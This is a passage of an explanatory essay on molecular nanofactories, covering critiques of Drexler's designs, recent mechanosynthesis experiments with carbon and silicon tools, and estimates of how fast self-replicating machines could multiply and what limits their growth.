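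Jones accepts that clean diamond surfaces should have very low friction. But he reports that Drexler's friction estimates turned out much too low where researchers had simulated the sliding of individual atoms, as one group did in 1992. Chemical bonds behave like ideal springs only when they stretch a little. When they stretch further, energy from the machine's intended motion turns into random vibration, which is heat.

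The heat matters because atoms rearrange much faster at higher temperatures. Suppose an atom vibrates ten trillion times a second, and each vibration gives it a small chance of crossing an energy barrier of about 195 zeptojoules to a different arrangement. The atom will stay in place for about a year at 300 kelvin, but for only about four minutes at 400 kelvin. A hot spot could therefore ruin a part that is durable at room temperature, unless its designer chose a structure with a higher barrier.

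Even so, friction is more likely to slow a nanofactory than to rule it out. Phoenix allowed 4,000 zeptojoules of friction for each atom placed, about 50 times the total heat per atom in Drexler's design. In theory, Phoenix's factory could still copy itself within a day, though it would need slower machinery and a larger cooling system.

Jones also doubted that the seal would hold. The factory has to let in feedstock while keeping out water and oxygen almost perfectly. Drexler cited the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that selective intake is possible, but Jones replied that these pumps work because they are flexible, and they let some wrong molecules through. A reader of his post suggested purifying the feedstock with conventional equipment before it enters the machine, which is a good answer for a factory but not for a device that has to work in blood. The motor, which *Nanosystems*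 describes only in outline, is a separate problem. It transfers charge by letting electrons jump a tiny gap, and the current changes so steeply with the width of the gap that vibration could upset it.

*Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology* (Freitas and Merkle, 2008) called several of Jones's objections "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones's reply, *Natural complexity, engineering simplicity*, said that this was still a matter of opinion and that knowing about a problem is different from solving it. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group that Freitas and Merkle founded, nonetheless includes Jones's concerns in its own list of unsolved problems and says that the list is almost certainly incomplete. None of the problems implies that a nanofactory would violate a known physical law. But several could make it slower,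 larger or more limited in what it can build, and the argument for catastrophe depends on its being fast and versatile.

### What calculation could establish by 2006

In 2003 the US Congress asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the national academies, whether molecular self-assembly could serve as a manufacturing method. A council committee also considered the larger question of factories, and published its findings in 2006 in *A Matter of Size*.

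Self-assembly, in which molecules drift together and form a structure without outside guidance, was already in use for materials and simple devices. The committee explained that it could not produce very complicated objects by itself, because each join can fail and simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. The chance of a flawless product therefore falls as the number of parts rises. If each join failed once in a million times, an object with a million joins would come out perfect about 37 percent of the time, and one with ten million joins about once in 22,000 attempts. Any process for building complex things needs sorting, correction or tighter control over how the parts move.

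Drexler's factory would have such control, but the committee found it hard to evaluate. His arguments used accepted science and the committee identified no specific error in them, but it had almost no experiments to test them against. It concluded that the range of reactions, the error rate, the speed and the energy efficiency could not be "reliably predicted at this time". These factors largely determine whether a nanofactory would be dangerous or only of interest in the laboratory.

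The committee added that a calculation can show that a structure would be stable but not how to make it. Many of the proposed parts might be easy to build, "but only by using tools that do not yet exist". The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space rockets and to studies of the space elevator, a cable that would carry loads into orbit. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator. Sound calculation is therefore some evidence that a machine is possible, but a poor guide to whether or when anyone will build it. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theoretical models.

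### What living cells prove

In his Physics World article, Jones calls cell biology Drexler's most compelling argument, because cells are full of working nanoscale machines. But in a comment reproduced in the blog post *Richard Jones Is Talking Sense* (2009), he describes *Soft Machines* as essentially a refutation of the attempt to justify Drexler's kind of nanotechnology by pointing to biology.

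Living cells disprove the crudest objections, made by some early critics, that heat or quantum uncertainty would prevent any molecular machine from working. Cells also prove that matter can follow stored instructions to build complicated molecules, and that a system made of such molecules can copy itself. Jones also regards organisms as proof that nanoscale machines can turn energy into motion, carry out chemical synthesis and process information, according to *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), recorded by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

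A nanofactory would have to do several things that cells do not. Its arms would work at least 25,000 times as fast as a ribosome, and if they made one error in a trillion steps, they would be 500 million times as accurate. Cells copy DNA far more accurately than they make protein, but they rely on proofreading and repair enzymes that work in water on one family of molecules. No organism builds with diamond or can switch from copying itself to making a computer.

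Some bacteria double in about 20 minutes, less than the hour that Freitas and Merkle infer for Drexler's factory. But they do this in a warm broth of ready-made nutrients, and each new cell has its own surface to take in food and lose heat. A kilogram of dense machinery would have to move materials and heat through internal channels. Bacteria therefore show that rapid self-copying is possible, but not that a factory full of stiff machinery could match their speed.

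Freitas and Merkle also cite non-biological machines that copy themselves. The Japanese company Fanuc opened a factory in 1998 in which robots helped make about a thousand robots a year, and in 2002 researchers built a small self-copying robot from Lego. All these machines started with ready-made parts. They show that self-copying isn't unique to life, but offer little evidence that a machine could make all its own parts from simple chemicals.

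*A Matter of Size* describes enzymes that work at unusually high temperatures and pressures, and synthetic relatives of proteins that hold rigid shapes. These examples weaken Smalley's claim that anything based on enzymes must stay close to "the meat and bone of biology", but they are still very different from dry machinery in a vacuum. Rintamaki, who is mostly sympathetic to *Nanosystems*, thinks cells are poor evidence for Drexler's chemistry because he considers their materials and surroundings radically different.

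### Does a factory have to outperform a cell?

Jones also told GiveWell that atomically precise manufacturing was unlikely to beat organisms at their own tasks. The molecular motors in muscle, for example, turn chemical energy into motion very efficiently. If evolution has brought such machines close to the limits of physics, engineers have little room to improve on them.

Drexler objected that evolution has never tested machines that work without water, so its products cannot show how good such machines would be. Jones agreed that a design can only be optimal for a particular environment. Jones's argument is therefore strong against a diamond robot that has to compete with bacteria in a pond, but much weaker against a sealed factory.

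A factory also doesn't have to be efficient to be useful. Phoenix's design would use 140 kilowatt-hours for each kilogram of product. At ten US cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity would cost 14 dollars, which is too much for bricks but trivial for computers, medical devices or weapons. The factory needs to make things that cells can't, at a cost someone will pay. Its waste heat would still be a problem, and would grow with every copy of the factory.

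The LessWrong essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right*, written by someone who admits to knowing little physics, takes this reasoning further. It supposes that biology is close to optimal at the nanoscale. Humans are biological machines, and they build power stations and chip factories. Engineered organisms might therefore grow the workers for a larger industrial system, or ordinary robots might build more robot factories without any nanotechnology. The essay cites an estimate that the number of such factories could double in about five weeks. At that rate, a billionfold increase would take nearly three years.

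This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that refuting Drexler would remove all danger from self-copying machines, but it doesn't make nanofactories more likely. A robotic industry needs mines, foundries and a great deal of space, so it lacks the small size that makes a nanofactory seem easy to hide. One commenter on the essay points out that existing machine shops could copy most of their equipment, but in practice they buy many parts from the wider economy, which can produce them much faster.

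### Possible in principle, and possible to build

Open Philanthropy based what it called a shallow investigation on interviews and earlier reports, and did not carefully weigh the arguments about physics and chemistry. Nobody it interviewed suggested that the Drexler–Smalley letters had settled the technical dispute. It contrasted the inconclusive verdict of *A Matter of Size* with a dismissive report by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, which had found no evidence for such machines in peer-reviewed literature. Open Philanthropy noted that the Royal Society's comments were brief and seemed to concern the older idea of free-moving assemblers, so it was unclear whether they applied to an enclosed factory.

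It was also unsure what its specialists meant by calling some form of the technology plausible. A specialist might accept that machines could place atoms precisely but doubt that they could make large objects, work quickly or copy themselves. Jones, for example, told GiveWell that he did not believe advanced nanotechnology could make most of the structures that physical law permits.

Rintamaki, who goes into more technical detail, concludes that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, even if real machines would be slower and weaker than *Nanosystems* suggests. He thinks the book already answers much of what Jones says about positioning, mechanosynthesis and error correction. He objects more strongly to Drexler's use of continuum models, which treat a solid as smooth material and ignore its individual atoms. He also thinks that friction in nanomachines is still poorly understood,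 and that small losses in many motors and gearboxes could add up and prevent a factory from copying itself in an hour. His chapter-by-chapter review covers only the first five of the book's sixteen chapters, so it doesn't reach the eighth, on mechanosynthesis, which bears most directly on Smalley's short list.

Freitas and Merkle point out that one workable design would prove a nanofactory possible, whereas a proof of impossibility would have to rule out every design. This is a good reason to doubt claims that nanofactories are impossible, but a weak reason to believe they are possible, since the same could be said of many machines that nobody will ever build, and no one has yet produced a complete atom-by-atom design. No known law forbids a machine that builds by mechanosynthesis, but nobody knows whether such a machine could reach the speed, accuracy and range of products that *Nanosystems*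 describes.

Whether anyone could build such a factory starting from existing technology is a separate question. Drexler's preferred route still starts with soft machines made of biological molecules. In an interview with Open Philanthropy (2015), he described an early device precise to about a nanometre. Its parts would be too flexible to position small molecules accurately, so it would uncover chosen sites on a surface, where building blocks drifting in the liquid would attach. Later machines would use stiffer materials and have finer control, and the last could work in a vacuum. Freitas would skip the soft machines and develop probe microscopes until they could build stiff structures directly.

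Drexler and Jones both prefer to start with soft machines. In their Physics World letters, *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*, they differ mainly over how to reach what Jones calls the same goal. Jones does not see how engineers would get from wet, flexible machines to dry, rigid ones, because each kind depends on conditions that would stop the other from working. By 2014 he considered the transition completely unclear, but had no specific technical reason to rule it out.

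Drexler and Jones also disagree about why progress has been slow. Drexler told Smalley that a "dangerous illusion" of infeasibility had held back American research. Jones blames the difficulty of the science, and told GiveWell that funders had probably spent around a billion pounds on scanning tunnelling microscopy, the main tool of the direct route. But little of that money went towards building a nanofactory, so the slow progress is weaker evidence against the design than a failed project would have been. In the discussion below his six challenges, Jones wrote that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop molecular manufacturing, he would reject it but award $2 million for preliminary studies and ask the applicants to return in two years.

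## How much of it has been built?

Only the direct route, which starts from probe microscopes, has so far produced results that closely resemble the chemistry of a nanofactory. By the summer of 2026, researchers in Ottawa had used mechanical force to place 18 carbon atoms in a chosen pattern on a silicon surface. Nobody has yet made a gear, an arm or any other working part this way.

### From xenon atoms to the Nottingham experiment

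A scanning tunnelling microscope images a surface by measuring the tiny current of electrons that jumps the gap between the surface and the microscope's needle. In 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM used such a needle to slide xenon atoms across nickel and spell out the company's initials. The xenon atoms rested loosely on the metal, so moving them did not make or break strong chemical bonds.

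Other researchers soon learned to break strong bonds too. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam et al., 2025) describes a method still important for making atomic-scale devices. Electrons from the needle knock single hydrogen atoms off a coated silicon surface, and a gas then reacts at the bare spots. Engineers have used this method to build transistors around a single atom. But the gas molecules land at random angles, and the method has achieved true atomic precision with only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

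In 2003, Oyabu and colleagues moved selected silicon atoms by mechanical force alone. They pressed gently on the atoms with the tip of an atomic force microscope, which senses the forces between its tip and the surface.

Freitas and Merkle wanted to do this kind of chemistry on diamond. Their Nanofactory Collaboration planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis, then assemble complex structures under program control, then run many tools in parallel. It hoped to finish these three stages by 2023 and have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all of its work was theoretical. In one simulation study, a tool that held a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms left the carbon on the diamond in only one of five attempts, and a version with silicon in place of germanium always failed. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time.

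Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham led the collaboration's only experimental team. He joined after a 2004 debate in which he argued that even the simplest proposed reaction was close to impossible in practice. His group began work on diamond in 2008 and gave up after ten months, having obtained only a few blurred images of the surface.

Moriarty's group ran into practical problems with diamond. An experimenter can often repair a damaged tip on silicon by pushing it into the surface, which leaves silicon atoms at its end. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back. Clean diamond surfaces were also much harder to prepare than silicon ones. Without a sharp image, the group could not have known whether a reaction had worked. It moved to silicon, where it built a tiny switch that the tip could flip by mechanical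 force.

In 2023, a computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym reviewed this history and judged the research on diamond "fairly dead". He guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Moriarty told him that nobody had yet used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Experimenters mostly pushed and pulled atoms across a surface, and Moriarty thought that routinely picking one up and putting it down was much harder.

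### A microscope the other way up

The research had continued at CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company with funding from the Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company. Freitas and Merkle co-wrote its main papers, and its tools resemble the ones they had designed on computers, with a small cage-shaped molecule that holds a pair of carbon atoms.

CBN first had to deal with the needle. In an ordinary microscope, nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the needle's end are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the needle touches something. The needle's chemical reactions depend on that arrangement, so it is a poor chemical tool.

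Barrera and colleagues therefore reversed the arrangement by building on the probe. Their probe is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. They heat it to 1,200 °C for about five minutes, which gives it a clean, flat top tens of nanometres across. Tall molecules are thinly scattered over the surface opposite. As the probe passes over one of these molecules, the current between them produces an image of the probe's top, with the molecule acting as the needle. The molecules also serve as the team's tools for building.

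Each tool molecule has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it. Three short legs attach the cage to the surface, and a pair of carbon atoms points upwards from the germanium. An iodine atom caps the pair and keeps it from reacting. To prepare the tool, an operator raises the voltage until the iodine comes off. The operator can tell that the tool is ready when the image loses detail and its height jumps by 0.2 to 0.3 nanometres.

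The operator changes tools by moving the probe over another molecule, and can use a fresh molecule to inspect the result of the previous step. Some molecules land in the wrong position, but the operator can avoid most of these because they are too short to produce a good image.

### Taking one hydrogen atom away

The first published reaction, in December 2025, removed hydrogen. Barrera and colleagues coated the probe with hydrogen atoms and cooled the microscope to 4.4 kelvin. They lined up a prepared tool with one of the hydrogen atoms, set the voltage to zero and moved the two towards each other. If nothing happened, they tried again 0.05 nanometres closer.

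At first, an energy barrier of about 190 zeptojoules keeps the hydrogen on the silicon. As the carbon comes nearer, the barrier shrinks and then disappears. The hydrogen moves to the carbon, releasing about 320 zeptojoules, and stays there when the tool withdraws. The movement of the probe therefore removes a barrier that an ordinary reaction would need heat to overcome.

The tool removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. It took the intended atom in 20 of those and a neighbouring one in the other seven. In the one failure, the tool apparently broke and the probe went too deep, which stripped hydrogen from a large area.

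### Adding carbon

A factory also has to add material. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) did this at 4 kelvin with the same tool and describe the work in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. The silicon atoms on the probe lie in rows separated by troughs. The team used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms, one on each side of a trough, leaving two reactive silicon atoms facing each other.

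The team then brought a prepared tool up beneath this gap, again at zero voltage. According to their simulation, the outer carbon atom bonds to one of the silicon atoms. As the tool withdraws, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair tips over and bonds to the second silicon atom, forming a bridge across the trough.

Smalley's "sticky fingers" might have ruined the reaction at this step. As the tool pulls away, the carbon is bonded to both the tool's germanium and the silicon, and it stays behind only if the germanium bond breaks first. The team calculated that the germanium bond was about 1 percent stronger than the silicon bond, a difference too small to predict the outcome reliably. In the experiment, the carbon usually stayed on the silicon.

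The tool placed the carbon pair as intended in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. An approach that changed nothing did not count as a failure, because the operators tried again a little closer. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. Pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

Cowie and colleagues also used a new tool to add a second carbon pair to one they had already placed on the surface, making a chain of four carbon atoms. They made two such chains side by side with four transfers. Multiplying the success rates of the four steps gives about a 70 percent chance of completing the sequence without a mistake.

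The team identified these structures by comparing their images with simulated ones, which is indirect evidence. The carbon pairs have further support from MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), who made the same structure by another method in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, stripping hydrogen from small molecules already stuck to silicon. The four-carbon chain has no such precedent. Its simulated image also has a feature the real image lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution.

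*Additive mechanosynthesis of carbon dimers through selective hydrogen depassivation* (Cowie and Inayeh, 2026) describes the placement of carbon pairs as the first controlled, repeatable example of adding material by mechanosynthesis. *Additive Mechanosynthesis of C2H Moieties on Si(100):H Using Inverted-Mode STM*, by another member of the company (Rohe, 2026), has since reported more reactions, which transfer carbon pairs carrying one or two hydrogen atoms.

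### A better tool for removing silicon

On bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating, the original tool was much less reliable. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that the tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. This uncertainty limited them to about five steps when aiming for a particular structure.

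They then redesigned the tool to remove silicon every time. They replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened its legs so that it could attach to the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin. The team used it to cut an L-shaped pattern of about ten missing atoms.

All 163 attempts produced the right kind of reaction, but not every product was flawless. Sometimes the tool dislodged a second silicon atom, which stayed loose on the surface. In one such case the team spotted the extra atom and removed it with another tool, a simple form of error correction. Even after 163 successes, the true failure rate could still be nearly 2 percent.

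| Operation | Temperature | Intended result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 20 of 28 (71%) | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other pair to four carbons | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
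| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 (100%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove silicon with the redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 (100%) | Blue and colleagues |

All of these results come from one company that wants to sell the technology. Blue and colleagues declare that financial interest. They treat their data as company property, and outside researchers have to request it.

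### Which doubts the experiments answer

*Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 essay in a cryonics publication, argues that the experiments turn Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections into design problems. Cryonics organisations have a stake in that conclusion because they hope such technology will repair frozen bodies, but the essay is right about these reactions. A single tool carried carbon to a chosen spot and released it without the help of other "fingers". Changing one atom in the tool and shortening its legs changed which reaction took place.

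Smalley's later objection, that only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably, has held up better. CBN's list includes removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding a few kinds of carbon fragment. It is growing but still very short compared with what a factory would need to make its own parts.

The experiments also make part of the 2023 review out of date. The review reported that placing a single carbon pair on a surface had proved too hard, and CBN has now done this hundreds of times. However, CBN works on silicon, and the Nottingham group's difficulties with diamond remain unsolved. The 60-year estimate assumed that research would continue at its 2023 pace. Research has clearly sped up since then, so the estimate no longer applies as it stands, but a few reactions on silicon are too little evidence to support a new date.

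Moriarty's remark about three-dimensional structures still mostly holds. The four-carbon chains rise above the surface and the L-shaped pit goes down into it, so the work is no longer entirely flat. But nobody has built even a small block with bonds running in every direction. The tools also can't routinely pick something up and put it down again. Chemists make each CBN tool with its carbon already attached, and the tool is used up once it delivers that carbon.

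CBN has reached the first stage of the Nanofactory Collaboration's plan, though with silicon in place of diamond, and has started on the second. In *A Mechanosynthesis Platform for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Durand, CBN's director of engineering, describes the controlled addition of atoms as still an important challenge for the field.

### The distance to an assembler

If each step succeeds with probability p and nobody corrects mistakes, a sequence of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 93 percent a step, a sequence of nine steps would succeed about half the time, and a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed about once in 1,400 attempts.

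An assembler would need far more than a hundred atoms. Freitas and Merkle give a chemical formula for one they designed, with 195,231,007 carbon atoms, 8,677,806 hydrogen atoms and 60 atoms of silicon and tin, or about 204 million in total. That is 11 million times as many as in CBN's largest carbon pattern. Placing the carbon two atoms at a time would take about 98 million steps. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, the builder would need a failure rate of no more than one in 140 million steps. CBN's current failure rate for placing a first pair is about one in 15.

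Drexler calculated that his robot arm might make one error in 10¹⁵ operations. The comparison with CBN is not quite fair, because CBN's tools are single molecules on flexible legs and his arm would be much stiffer. But CBN's errors occurred at 4 kelvin, where heat shakes an arm only about a ninth as much as at room temperature, so heat is unlikely to be their main cause. When the tool wrongly took a hydrogen atom, Cowie and colleagues suspected that it had bent sideways, that the probe had been slightly out of place, or that the hydrogen had crossed the gap by quantum tunnelling, none of which further cooling would prevent.

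A 93 percent success rate would be much less daunting if an operator could detect and undo every failure, because a hundred steps would then need only about eight extra attempts. CBN already takes an image after each approach and can sometimes repair a mistake. Other damage is harder to undo. For example, a site that has lost a silicon atom needs a tool that can put one back, and CBN's published tools only remove silicon.

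Constant inspection is also slow. The arms in *Nanosystems*, at a million operations a second, would have no time to take a picture after each one. At an illustrative rate of one carbon pair a minute, the 98 million steps would take about 186 years. Automation could shorten this, though a single probe would still do one operation at a time. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States can already manipulate individual molecules.

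The supply of tools would not prevent a laboratory instrument from building one assembler. Each pair of carbon atoms uses up one tool molecule, so the assembler would need about 98 million of them. Spaced 100 nanometres apart, far enough that their images don't overlap much, they would fit on about a square millimetre of silicon. A factory that runs for years would need to reload its tools, which CBN has not demonstrated.

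### The other route: DNA and protein

The soft machines of Drexler's preferred route and CBN's single probe have opposite strengths. Chemists can make enormous numbers of biological molecules at once, but the results are flexible and work in water. Ventura (2026), in *Engines of Creation at 40*, says researchers can now fold DNA into programmed shapes and use AI to predict and design proteins. Protein design matters most for Drexler's plan, whose first step has been designed proteins since 1981.

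DNA origami can already produce cubes, spheres and tiny flasks, and one team has used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. A British group built a molecular arm that picks up a smaller molecule, carries it to another site and releases it, which no single CBN tool can do. The group moves the arm by chemical changes, such as making the solution more or less acidic. Every arm in the flask receives the same signal, so there is no direct way to send one arm somewhere different from its neighbours.

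Ventura points out that a molecular machine is not necessarily an assembler. The British arm, for example, moves a cargo between two fixed sites but does not build a solid object. Neither folded DNA nor designed proteins have yet built the stiff parts that Drexler's later machines would need. The 2023 review also questioned whether a soft machine would help with the chemistry. A flexible biological arm would still have to stop reactive tools from sticking to one another, and would hold them less steadily than a computer-controlled probe.

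## How fast could replicating machines multiply, and what limits them?

Nobody has built a machine that makes all its own parts from raw materials, so every estimate of how fast such machines could multiply comes from calculation or comparison with living things.

### The growth formula

Rearranging the formula for exponential manufacturing gives the time that a stock with doubling time T needs to grow from a mass M₀ to a mass M:

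t = T × log₂(M / M₀)

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the increase. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and a millionfold increase takes twenty. With a doubling time of one hour, one day or five weeks, a stock grows a thousandfold in ten hours, ten days or fifty weeks. A larger starting stock saves little time, because ten machines are only 3.3 doublings ahead of one.

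The one-hour figure is Freitas and Merkle's for the factory in *Nanosystems*, and the one-day figure matches Drexler's simple assembler. But the five-week figure is for a machine shop that works in steel.

### Estimates for large machines

The five-week figure comes from *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (Carl Feynman, 2024), an essay by an engineer. He describes an "Autofac", a metal shed about a metre across that weighs 50 kilograms and contains robot arms and small machine tools. Software in a distant data centre runs it. An operator feeds in 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the Autofac builds another one.

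Feynman starts from the time a human machinist would need to build a complete machine shop. He subtracts the cost of the steel from the price of the tools and treats the rest as wages, which gives about a year. One professional machinist agreed with this estimate. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of normal size, so at the same speed they finish each movement in a fifth of the time. The machine works around the clock, which divides the time by four, but it is clumsier than a person, which doubles it. One year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 is a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

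The weakest number is the first one, a guess by a commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* that copying a machine shop would take about five years, even without the electronics and other parts it can't make. Feynman's other adjustments would reduce that to a doubling time of six months.

In a 1980 summer study, NASA looked at a much larger machine. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), a chapter of the study's report, proposes landing a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon that would mine lunar soil and build its own mass in equipment every year. The team assumed the one-year figure, then estimated the machinery and power needed to meet it. After a year of setup and nine doublings, the factory would be equivalent to 512 seeds and could make 51,200 tonnes a year. For comparison, Freitas and Merkle report an estimate that a 100-tonne lunar plant unable to copy itself would take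 6,000 years to make a million tonnes of solar cells.

The NASA team also calculated faster growth in which all the existing factories work together to build the next one. Two factories finish it in half a year, and three in a third of a year. The number of factories then grows by a factor of about 2.72 a year instead of 2, reaching 12,367 after ten years. Published growth times sometimes assume this faster pattern, which makes them about 30 percent shorter than times calculated from doublings.

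Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on robot factories run by AI, also estimates an initial doubling time of about a year. American manufacturing uses physical capital worth about twice its annual output, so it would need roughly two years to produce equipment of equal value. Forethought expects better management by AI to shorten this. It also expects robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, so that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the stock. It puts the shortest doubling time at days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks.

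| System | Doubling time | Time for thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Factory in *Nanosystems* | About 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Phoenix's factory | 9 to 15 hours | 4 to 6 days |
| Drexler's simple assembler | About 1 day | 10 days |
| Carl Feynman's machine shop | 5 weeks | 50 weeks |
| First robot factories (Forethought) | About 1 year | 10 years |
| NASA's lunar factory | 1 year (assumed) | 10 years |

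Small things generally copy themselves faster than large ones. Freitas and Merkle plotted 126 species and nine real or proposed machines, and found that copying time rises roughly as the fourth root of mass. Their trend line gives about seven months for a one-kilogram replicator. A nanofactory of that mass that doubled in an hour would be about 5,000 times faster. Tiny machines working in parallel would do its chemistry, but it would still have to assemble and supply a kilogram of machinery. Although the trend line is not a law of physics, it is another reason not to judge a desktop factory by the speed of bacteria, which weigh about a trillionth of a gram.

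### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could in principle build another as complicated as itself. The apparent obstacle is that a machine tool is usually more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that copies itself seems to need a full description of itself inside it, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

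His solution has three components and a tape. Component A reads a tape and builds whatever it describes. Component B copies tapes. Component C makes B copy the tape and A build the machine the tape describes, then attaches the new tape to the new machine. If the tape describes A, B and C, the result is a second complete machine with its own tape. This avoids the endless regress because the machine both follows the tape as instructions and copies it without interpreting it.

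Cells do much the same, since they read their DNA to make proteins and also copy it. *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (Jun, Si and colleagues, 2017) describes the cell's protein-making machinery as a realisation of von Neumann's constructor.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the physical version of von Neumann's self-copying machine, which sits in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, tests whether it is the one specified on the tape, and throws it back if it isn't. Von Neumann did not say where the parts come from, and he left the energy supply for later. He proved that self-copying involves no logical contradiction, but he did not show that a machine could make its own motors from ore, which is where most of the engineering difficulty lies.

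### Closure

Freitas and Merkle divide closure into three requirements. The system must be able to process matter in every way needed to build itself, generate enough energy in the right forms, and control the whole process. For the parts, they take three tests from the NASA study: whether the system can make every kind of part, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

Closing the last gaps is hard because filling one tends to open others. If a factory can't make its own ball bearings, the designer adds a bearing machine, which may contain parts that the factory can't make either. According to *Self Replicating Lunar Factory*, the parts list stops growing only if each part adds, on average, fewer than one new part. If that average is r, a list of 1,000 parts grows to 1,000 / (1 − r), which is 2,000 when r is 0.5 and 10,000 when r is 0.9.

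The list can end, since the factories of the United States, taken together, can make everything in them. But they need millions of people and mines across a continent. The NASA team did not know how small a machine economy could be and still support itself, and no later work cited here has established this.

Studies of lunar industry in the late 1970s concluded that a plant there could make 90 to 96 percent of what it needed. Engineers call the parts it would have to import "vitamin parts", by analogy with the vitamin C that people have to get from food. A plant that makes 96 percent of its own mass still needs 4 tonnes of imports for every 100 tonnes of growth. If a supplier can deliver only one tonne a month, the plant can't grow by more than 25 tonnes a month, no matter how large it becomes. Growth is then linear, and each doubling takes longer than the last.

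The Autofac would need a supply of "vitamin parts", the components it cannot make itself. It is 92 percent steel and 6 percent lubricant and cutting fluid, and the remaining 2 percent includes all its electronics. Feynman's plan reaches a billion machines in three years, which would require suppliers to ship a billion one-kilogram packs of these parts. Several people who commented on his essay thought he had underestimated these inputs, especially chips, motor controllers and hard cutting tools. One commenter pointed out that manufacturers use plastics and carbide tools because they are cheaper, so a shop that avoids them will be less productive than the economy it is meant to outgrow.

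Microchips are the hardest parts for large replicating machines to make for themselves. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as one of its products and takes 24 days to make its own mass in chips. Drexler's robot arm has only about 50 parts, so it weighs about 50 times as much as its average part. It would also make computers with the same chemistry it uses to make gears. In theory, a nanofactory should therefore find it easier than a steel workshop to make all its own parts, provided the chemistry covers all the materials it needs.

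### What ends exponential growth

Freitas and Merkle list the conditions that exponential growth needs: plentiful materials, energy and instructions, somewhere to put the waste, room to spread, and machines that last long enough to make copies. When one of these runs short, growth slows to a lower rate or stops. The standard model is the logistic equation

dN/dt = R × N × (1 − N/K)

where N is the number of replicators, R their growth rate without constraints, and K the largest number the surroundings can support. While N is small, growth is nearly exponential. At half of K, each replicator produces copies at half its original rate, and as N approaches K growth stops. Bacteria in a flask show a similar curve. Jun and colleagues describe a lag while the cells adapt, a period of exponential growth, and a levelling off as the nutrients run out.

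Power supply could limit a nanofactory's growth very early. The factory in *Nanosystems* gives off 1.1 kilowatt-hours of heat for each kilogram it makes. If it uses about that much electricity and has a 20-kilowatt supply, which is generous for a house, one kilogram of factory would double four times in about four hours. It would then be making about 18 kilograms of new machinery an hour, the most the supply can support. It would reach a tonne after about two and a half days, compared with ten hours if power were unlimited. At Phoenix's 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, producing a tonne with the same supply would take almost ten months.

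The Autofac's figures are of the same order. It draws 3 kilowatts for five weeks to build 50 kilograms, which is about 50 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. A billion of them would need three terawatts, nearly the world's average electricity consumption. Feynman suggests having them build windmills on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the spacing of the windmills would limit their number.

Space can run out before energy does. If factories sit on the ground and each builds its copies next to itself, the ones in the middle are soon surrounded. With six-sided factories, doubling stops after five generations. After that, only the factories at the edge have room to build copies, and the total grows roughly as the square of time. The NASA team answered that channels could carry material to the factories in the middle. People could also move a nanofactory's copies elsewhere by lorry, so crowding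 matters mainly for machines that can't be moved.

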